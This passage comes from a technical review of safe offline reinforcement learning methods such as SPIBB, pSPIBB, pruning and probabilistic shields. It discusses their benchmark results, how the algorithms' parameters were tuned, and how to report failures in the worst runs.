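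| | Trials | Successes | Separate estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Room 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 10, standard SPIBB would keep the baseline's probability of driving forward in both rooms. The parametric version, pSPIBB, adds up the trials from both rooms, so each room has a count of 10 and an estimate of 7/10. It can then change the policy in both.

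pSPIBB pools the counts for two actions only if all their outcomes have matching probabilities. If the robot could also tip over in a third room, pSPIBB would not pool that room's counts with the others, even if the probability of a good grip were the same.

The same paper adds a way to discard actions before looking at any data. For each state, the method calculates the return the agent can guarantee under the worst random outcomes. If an action can't reach that return even under the best outcomes, no optimal policy uses it. Suppose one route guarantees a return of at least 5 and another can never give more than 3. The method discards the second route, so SPIBB no longer has to copy the baseline's probability of taking it. This pruning requires the rewards and a map of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

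The experiments tested standard SPIBB, pSPIBB and the pruned versions with 1,024 random seeds on five tasks. Each baseline was the optimal policy with some probability moved from the best action to the others.

| Task | States | Actions | Probability moved from the best action | What saved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1/2 | pooling |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1/5 | pooling |
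| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 1/20 | pruning |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 1/20 | both |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 1/20 | pooling |

All versions used a threshold of 200, and the researchers repeated the rock-paper-scissors experiment with a threshold of 1,000. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors. Pruning reduced it by a factor of about 100 on Taxi and Pac-Man, and using both methods on Taxi reduced it the most.

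The size of the saving on the gridworld is plausible because a single slip probability governs all of the grid's roughly 100 state-action pairs. Each move therefore helps to estimate the outcomes of moves elsewhere, including those that the baseline almost never makes.

The researchers also tried a more exact form of pruning with SMT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. On the gridworld, one solver took six hours to show that a single state-action pair could not be pruned, and another had returned no result after twelve. The researchers left this method out of the main comparison.

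### Why pooling can make the worst runs worse

On Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some runs ended below the baseline, and the 10%- and 1%-CVaR fell further with pooling than without it. The researchers explain that with pooling, one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs.

One example is a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, against an opponent that tends to play whatever would have beaten the player's previous move. After the player has chosen rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock or scissors with probability 0.3 each. Scissors then earns the player 0.1 on average, paper earns 0 and rock loses 0.1.

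With 200 observations of the opponent's reply to rock, paper looks at least as good as scissors about 16% of the time, compared with about 1% with 1,000 observations. Standard SPIBB can make the same mistake, but separately in each state, so lucky and unlucky estimates partly cancel out. With pooling, the mistake affects every round that follows a rock. In the experiment, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the bad runs and kept most of the data saving.

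The paper states that pSPIBB is guaranteed to perform at least as well as standard SPIBB. Pooling can only reduce the number of state-action pairs that must follow the baseline, so pSPIBB can choose from more policies. But this wider choice does not guarantee a higher true return in every run, as the CVaR curves show.

All versions had the same threshold, so the theorem's limit on loss is roughly the same with and without pooling, apart from the predicted improvement. The researchers note that every observed loss was within this limit, which was about 41 for rock-paper-scissors at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. No policy could have exceeded either limit, because the opponent's bias is worth at most 0.1 per round and every policy therefore has an expected total between about −2 and +2.

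Pooling also works only if the operator is right about which probabilities are equal. If room 2's floor were more slippery than the other room's, the pooled estimate would be wrong for both rooms, and more data would not correct it.

### Removing dangerous actions with a shield

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a filter that stops an agent from choosing actions with too high a risk of ending in a bad state. Shields usually need a correct model of the dangers. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes one from the dataset instead, although the operator still has to say which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method has four steps:

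1. Estimate each transition probability and put an interval around it. The interval extends √(log(2/δ_T)/(2N)) to each side, where N is the action's count and δ_T is 0.1 divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action, calculate the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the best choices afterwards.
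3. Remove the action if the corresponding risk of failure is θ or more.
4. Remove the same actions from the baseline, dividing their probability equally among the remaining actions in that state, and run SPIBB on what is left.

If the baseline's probabilities in a state are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the shield removes the last action, the shielded baseline is (0.6, 0.4, 0). SPIBB then copies these new probabilities wherever data are scarce.

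The researchers compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each, so the 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst ten runs. Both versions used the same threshold, which the researchers tuned without trying to make the guarantee on returns meaningful.

| Task | States | N∧ | θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems with five traps | 50 | 3 | 0.2 | mean slightly below zero on the smallest datasets, but better than without the shield |
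| Wet Chicken | 26 | 7 | 0.2 | mean above zero |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 3 | 0.2 | almost no policies with a negative return |
| Pacman | 117,649 | 3 | 0.01 | worst 1% of runs better than the average without the shield at every dataset size |

On small datasets, the shield improved both the mean and the 1%-CVaR, and the gain in the 1%-CVaR was generally larger. On large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well. Adding the shield to DUIPI produced much the same pattern.

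The baselines made many mistakes that a shield could correct, because they acted at random 95% of the time on Wet Chicken and half the time on the other tasks. If the data contain a random step towards a trap only a few times, unshielded SPIBB has to keep that step, whereas a shield can remove it. A working controller probably avoids the obvious dangers already, so a shield would help less there.

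On the smallest datasets, the shield relies almost entirely on the map of possible transitions, which plain SPIBB does not use. The shield's estimates of risk are too imprecise to explain the gain. The random problems have about 800 possible transitions, so the interval extends about 2.2/√N to each side, where N is the count. At a count of 3, this is 1.27, which covers every possible probability. The count must reach about 480 to reduce it to 0.1.

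If no action in a state passes the test, the program keeps the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others with nearly the same risk. The safety theorem does not cover such states, because it assumes that at least one action always passes.

### Avoiding bad states is a different promise

A shielded policy can avoid every unsafe state and still be worse than the baseline. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal with probability 75% and a trap with probability 25%, for an average return of 0.75, while a safe detour has a return of 0.6. A baseline that takes the shortcut 80% of the time has an average return of 0.72. With θ = 0.2, the shield removes the shortcut, so the new policy never enters the trap but has a return of only 0.6, which counts as a baseline shortfall.

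SPIBB's guarantee does not prevent this, because after shielding it is relative to the shielded baseline, whose return here is also 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that a shield can block actions that offer a high reward at a small risk.

Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, shows the same difference. On small datasets, the shielded methods learned to avoid the holes but did not reach the goal, so their returns were close to zero. That is better than a half-random baseline that keeps falling in, but it would be much worse than a baseline that usually reached the goal.

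The threshold θ does not limit the policy's total risk either. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of ending in a trap and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a safe exit is available. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows this action every time because the agent could still leave safely afterwards. A policy that tries it ten times before leaving has a 65% chance of ending in the trap. The researchers chose to ignore past risks because tracking them would make the calculation much harder.

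The evidence on safety is also indirect. In these tasks only unsafe states have negative rewards, so the researchers treat a negative return as a sign of unsafe behaviour. But a policy that usually reaches the goal and sometimes falls into a trap can still have a positive return. The paper does not report how often the learned policies entered unsafe states, or in how many runs they did worse than the original baseline.

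More data can make the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrow, more actions pass the test, including some that the shield had correctly removed. The researchers used the same θ for all dataset sizes and chose a value that worked well on small datasets, where the shield helps most.

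## How much the rankings depend on tuning and test design

The researchers who tested the shield could pick a θ that worked well on small datasets because they knew the true MDP. Almost every parameter in these benchmarks comes from this kind of search. According to their published procedure, Laroche and colleagues train a policy for every parameter value on every dataset, record its return in the true MDP, and report the value that did best. They state in a checklist that they need no validation set because they test in the true environment. Scholl and colleagues likewise ran a grid search on each task and describe their parameters as "solely optimized for performance".

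An operator can't choose settings this way without deploying the candidate policies, so the researchers used information that an operator lacks. Luck had little effect on their choice, because they compared values over 10,000 runs or more. Their results show how well each algorithm can perform at a good setting, but not how difficult it is to find one.

### The chosen values

The table lists the values behind the main comparisons. The 2019 columns combine work by Laroche and colleagues and by Nadjahi and colleagues, who added Soft-SPIBB. A dash means the algorithm was not in the test.

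| Algorithm and parameter | Gridworld, 2019 | Random problems, 2019 | Random problems, 2022 | Wet Chicken, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP, κ | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 2 |
| SPIBB, N∧ | 20 (one of several) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε | – | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN, N∧ | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| DUIPI, ξ | – | – | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| HCPI, δ | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
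| Robust MDP, δ | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – |

Simão and colleagues also used a threshold of 7 for SPIBB. Later studies used thresholds outside the range of 7 to 20. The 2025 work on shared parameters used 200, and the 2026 work on shields used 3 on three of its four tasks.

The best parameter value depends on whether the search optimises the mean or the tail. For HCPI, Laroche and colleagues found the highest mean at δ = 1, but that setting was strongly unsafe on small datasets, so they chose 0.9 as a compromise. Scholl and colleagues do not specify which measure their search optimised. Suppose a method has a mean of 0.6 and a 1%-CVaR of −0.5 at one setting, and 0.45 and 0 at another. Researchers who tune for the mean will choose the first setting and judge the method unsafe, while those who tune for the tail will choose the second and will not. Plotting the mean against the CVaR for every setting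 would avoid this by letting readers compare methods at the same level of safety.

### How much of κ's spread is reward scale

The largest κ in the table is 667 times the smallest, partly because κ is measured in units of reward. An operator who switched from dollars to cents would need a κ 100 times as large to get the same policy. The same switch would not change N∧, ξ or ε, because N∧ is a number of observations, ξ is a number of standard deviations and ε has no unit.

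The next table compares the two tasks from 2022. It divides κ by the range of possible returns (1 on the random problems, 80 on Wet Chicken) and by the difference in return between the optimal and random policies. That difference is 22.4 on Wet Chicken and about 0.5 on the random problems, assuming as before that the optimal and random returns there are 0.6 and 0.1.

| Parameter | Random problems | Wet Chicken | Larger value divided by smaller |
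|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.05 | 2 | 40 |
| κ divided by the range of returns | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2 |
| κ divided by optimal minus random return | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| N∧ for SPIBB | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| ε for Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ξ for DUIPI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The difference in reward scale therefore accounts for roughly the whole factor of 40. After rescaling, κ is about as stable across these two tasks as SPIBB's threshold. SPIBB still has a practical advantage because its user doesn't need to know the scale of the returns.

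Scale cannot explain the remaining 17-fold difference in κ, between 0.003 and 0.05 on the random problems, because the rewards and the discount factor were the same in both years. Nadjahi and colleagues found that RaMDP stopped heading for the goal once κ reached 0.0035, yet in 2022 it had one of the two best means at a κ 14 times as large. Laroche and colleagues had also tried 0.05, one of the 21 values they searched from 0.0001 to 100.

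The most likely explanation is that the 2019 and 2022 programs differ. As the gridworld section argued, the penalties at these values of κ are too small to make the goal unattractive unless the program also penalises the goal state. The 2019 program may have done so, and the success of κ = 0.05 in 2022 supports this without proving it. If it did, much of RaMDP's apparent sensitivity to κ in 2019 came from the implementation, and the 2019 finding that no κ made RaMDP safe with a strong baseline covers only part of the useful range. RaMDP's worst runs were still very poor in 2022, so the evidence against its safety does not come from the 2019 program alone.

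Such details can change a result greatly, as they did on the helicopter task. Laroche and colleagues tried RaMDP with κ from 0.001 to 0.1, and it stayed far below the baseline. Later in 2019, Nadjahi and colleagues reported a mean of 3.21 for RaMDP on datasets of the same size, against 2.30 for the baseline. They had changed the software library and the way counts were estimated. On this continuous task, each count is a sum of the similarities of nearby observations. In the newer version, similarity falls to zero at a fifth of the earlier distance, so the counts are smaller and the same κ gives a larger penalty.

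### Competitors without their safeguards

The 2019 tests set δ = 0.9, so HCPI's lower bound had a confidence level of only 10%. At that level, the t-quantile in HCPI's formula is negative, which puts the "lower bound" about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate. This favors candidates whose value is uncertain.

In the one-state example, HCPI returned the baseline at 95% confidence. At 10% confidence, its bound is 7.6 for always taking action 4 and 3.3 for the baseline, so it would always take action 4, as Basic RL does.

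HCPI was nevertheless close to safe on the gridworld, perhaps because of its importance weights. If the learned policy chooses one fixed action per cell, only trajectories that match it on every move count towards the estimate of its value. If the baseline agrees with it on 80% of moves, only 1.4% of 19-move trajectories will match. A small test set may contain no matches, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both zero and HCPI keeps the baseline.

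These runs can't show that HCPI is unsafe at the confidence levels its designers had in mind. They do suggest that it rarely improves on the baseline at those levels, since the researchers lowered the confidence to get better performance. The highest confidence in their search was 90%.

Laroche and colleagues also switched off the safety tests of Robust MDP and RaMDP because the tests always failed. With the tests on, both methods would have returned the baseline in every run, so they would never have performed worse or better than it. The conclusion that RaMDP is unsafe therefore applies to the method without its test and with a penalty of 0.003, about 33,000 times smaller than the 100 prescribed by the theory.

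The comparison is still fair in one respect, because SPIBB had no useful guarantee at its tuned threshold either.

Basic RL, by contrast, had a safeguard in the 2019 tests because it gave unseen actions a pessimistic starting value. This makes it almost the same as R-MIN with a threshold of 0, so R-MIN at its tuned threshold of 3 differs from it mainly in how it treats actions seen one to three times. Without the safeguard, Basic RL would have looked worse, as DUIPI did before its 2022 repair.

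### What the test problems leave out

All the baselines in the core comparisons choose some of their actions at random. If they did not, every algorithm here that avoids unseen actions would copy the baseline in the states the data covers, and there would be nothing to compare. The results therefore apply only to operators whose policy already includes some random actions, or who are willing to add them, as Scholl and colleagues did on Wet Chicken.

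On the random problems the baseline is also a degraded version of the optimal policy, which favours methods that copy it where data are scarce. The randomly placed mistakes and the second goal in the later tests offset part of this advantage. Laroche and colleagues tried several ways to build a baseline and found "a moderate sensitivity" to the choice, but they report results for only one. The hand-written rule on Wet Chicken isn't derived from the optimal policy, and the restricting methods still had the best results in the lower tail there. Their safety advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on how the random benchmark builds its baselines.

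The core comparisons use problems with at most 50 states, so each run takes little compute. The full 2019 benchmark on discrete problems took one day on 100 processors. A single helicopter run took about an hour, so 100,000 of them on one graphics processor would take more than 11 years. Later studies use problems with up to 117,649 states, but they mostly compare SPIBB with its own extensions. It is still unknown how RaMDP would rank against SPIBB on a discrete problem with thousands of states.

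The 2019 studies by Laroche and colleagues and Nadjahi and colleagues also share a code repository and two of their three authors. Both papers find that RaMDP avoids the goal when κ is above about 0.0035, but an error in the RaMDP program could affect both, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. Neither release includes the code for the parameter search, which the authors say should be easy to rewrite.

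In every study the researchers tested methods of their own, and researchers tend to know how to set up their own algorithms better than a competitor's. SPIBB came first in the studies by its inventors, and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the best of its family in the study that introduced it. The 2022 study is a partial check on the earlier ones, because its authors had found a flaw in the proof for Soft-SPIBB and still found the SPIBB family safer with little data. One of them, Steffen Udluft, had helped develop both DUIPI and the Wet Chicken task, but DUIPI's mean on Wet Chicken was among the worst, which is some evidence against favouritism.

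### Choosing parameters from the dataset alone

A simple way to tune without the true MDP is to train one policy per setting and keep the one with the highest estimated value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies this to a system that decides how long buses should wait at stops. It ranks policies by the average value that the learning algorithm itself estimated in its last round of training.

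On the discrete benchmarks, this rule would favour N∧ = 0, which is Basic RL and removes the caution the rule is supposed to tune. Raising N∧ only shrinks the set of policies Π_b-SPIBB can choose from, so it can never raise the highest estimated return. In the one-state example, the rule would pick the policy with an estimated return of 4, even though its true return could be 0.

The estimate has to come from data that the algorithm did not use for training. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many evaluation methods have their own parameters, which researchers usually tune in the real environment. Its tuning method, TOReL, uses only offline data and found settings with high true returns for several algorithms and datasets. Other papers study how to choose between evaluation methods, including *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection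 for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

Small discrete problems allow a simpler solution. The operator can train on one half of the dataset, estimate a second model from the other half, and calculate each policy's exact return in that second model. The only remaining choice is what value to give actions that are missing from the second half.

Suppose that moving left, away from the goal, appears twice in the gridworld data, once in each half, and that the agent slipped into the goal in the training half. The same slip has a 5% chance of occurring in the other half, so the check exposes the mistake 95% of the time. If the action appears only in the training half, the second model contains no data on it. Giving such actions the lowest value would lead to a more cautious setting. However, splitting the data means that each policy learns from only half of it. Retraining on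 the full dataset with the chosen setting would fix this, but the check would not cover the retrained policy.

A benchmark could treat parameter selection as part of each algorithm, so that every method receives a dataset and returns a policy with no parameter set in advance. The published procedure already trains a policy for every setting on every dataset, so the additional computation would be manageable. Such a test would measure how much performance each method loses when it must choose its parameters from the dataset, which the present results leave out.

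Another option is to count trial deployments. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Kurenkov and Kolesnikov showed each algorithm's performance as a function of the number of policies the user may try in the real environment. On the gridworld, only one of the five plotted values of κ worked well, so an operator who tried them in random order would need three deployments on average to find it. Π≤b-SPIBB was safe at every plotted threshold. For safe policy improvement, each trial should also count as a risk, since the policy being tried may be worse than the baseline.

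Researchers could also fix the parameters on one task and test them on another. The value N∧ = 10 from the random problems is close to the tuned value of 7 on Wet Chicken, but κ = 0.05 is 40 times too small there, so a fair test would rescale κ first.

### Reporting the failures

Much of the recent advice on statistics in reinforcement learning addresses studies with very few runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs and 22% with five. The discrete benchmarks use enough runs to avoid this problem in their mean scores, but the 1%-CVaR averages only the worst 1% of runs. Scholl's standard errors show that the worst 100 of 10,000 runs are enough to detect the main differences in the 2022 results. The studies from 2023 to 2026 used about 1,000 runs, which leaves only about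 10 for the 1%-CVaR. With the same spread, its standard error would be about three times as large.

The interquartile mean, a popular remedy, would make matters worse because it can hide the rare bad runs that matter in a safety test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this measure, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021. It drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, which keeps a few unusual runs from deciding a comparison. Basic RL on the parcel problem with 100 trips would have an interquartile mean of exactly 1, the optimum, although 0.7% of its runs score −9.

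Bootstrap intervals suit the tail better. They are computed by resampling the recorded runs many times and recalculating the measure each time, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them for skewed scores. The book also advises a correction when a study makes many comparisons. A heat map with nine baseline qualities and eight dataset sizes has 72 cells. If every true difference were zero and each cell had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three or four cells would look significant by chance on average, so a single pale red cell is weak evidence that an algorithm is unsafe.

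The core discrete comparisons omit the share of runs that score below the baseline, which would be the most useful addition. The programs already record every run's score, so finding this share only requires counting the scores below the baseline. It could be reported with a Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses for the probability that a training run succeeds. When none of 50 runs succeeded, the 95% interval was 0% to 7.1%.

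The same formula shows what larger studies could establish about shortfalls:

| Runs | Shortfalls | 95% interval for the shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.38% to 0.66% |

In the 2019 procedure, all the algorithms also learn from the same datasets, so researchers could report how often RaMDP fell below the baseline on a dataset where SPIBB did not, and how often the reverse happened.
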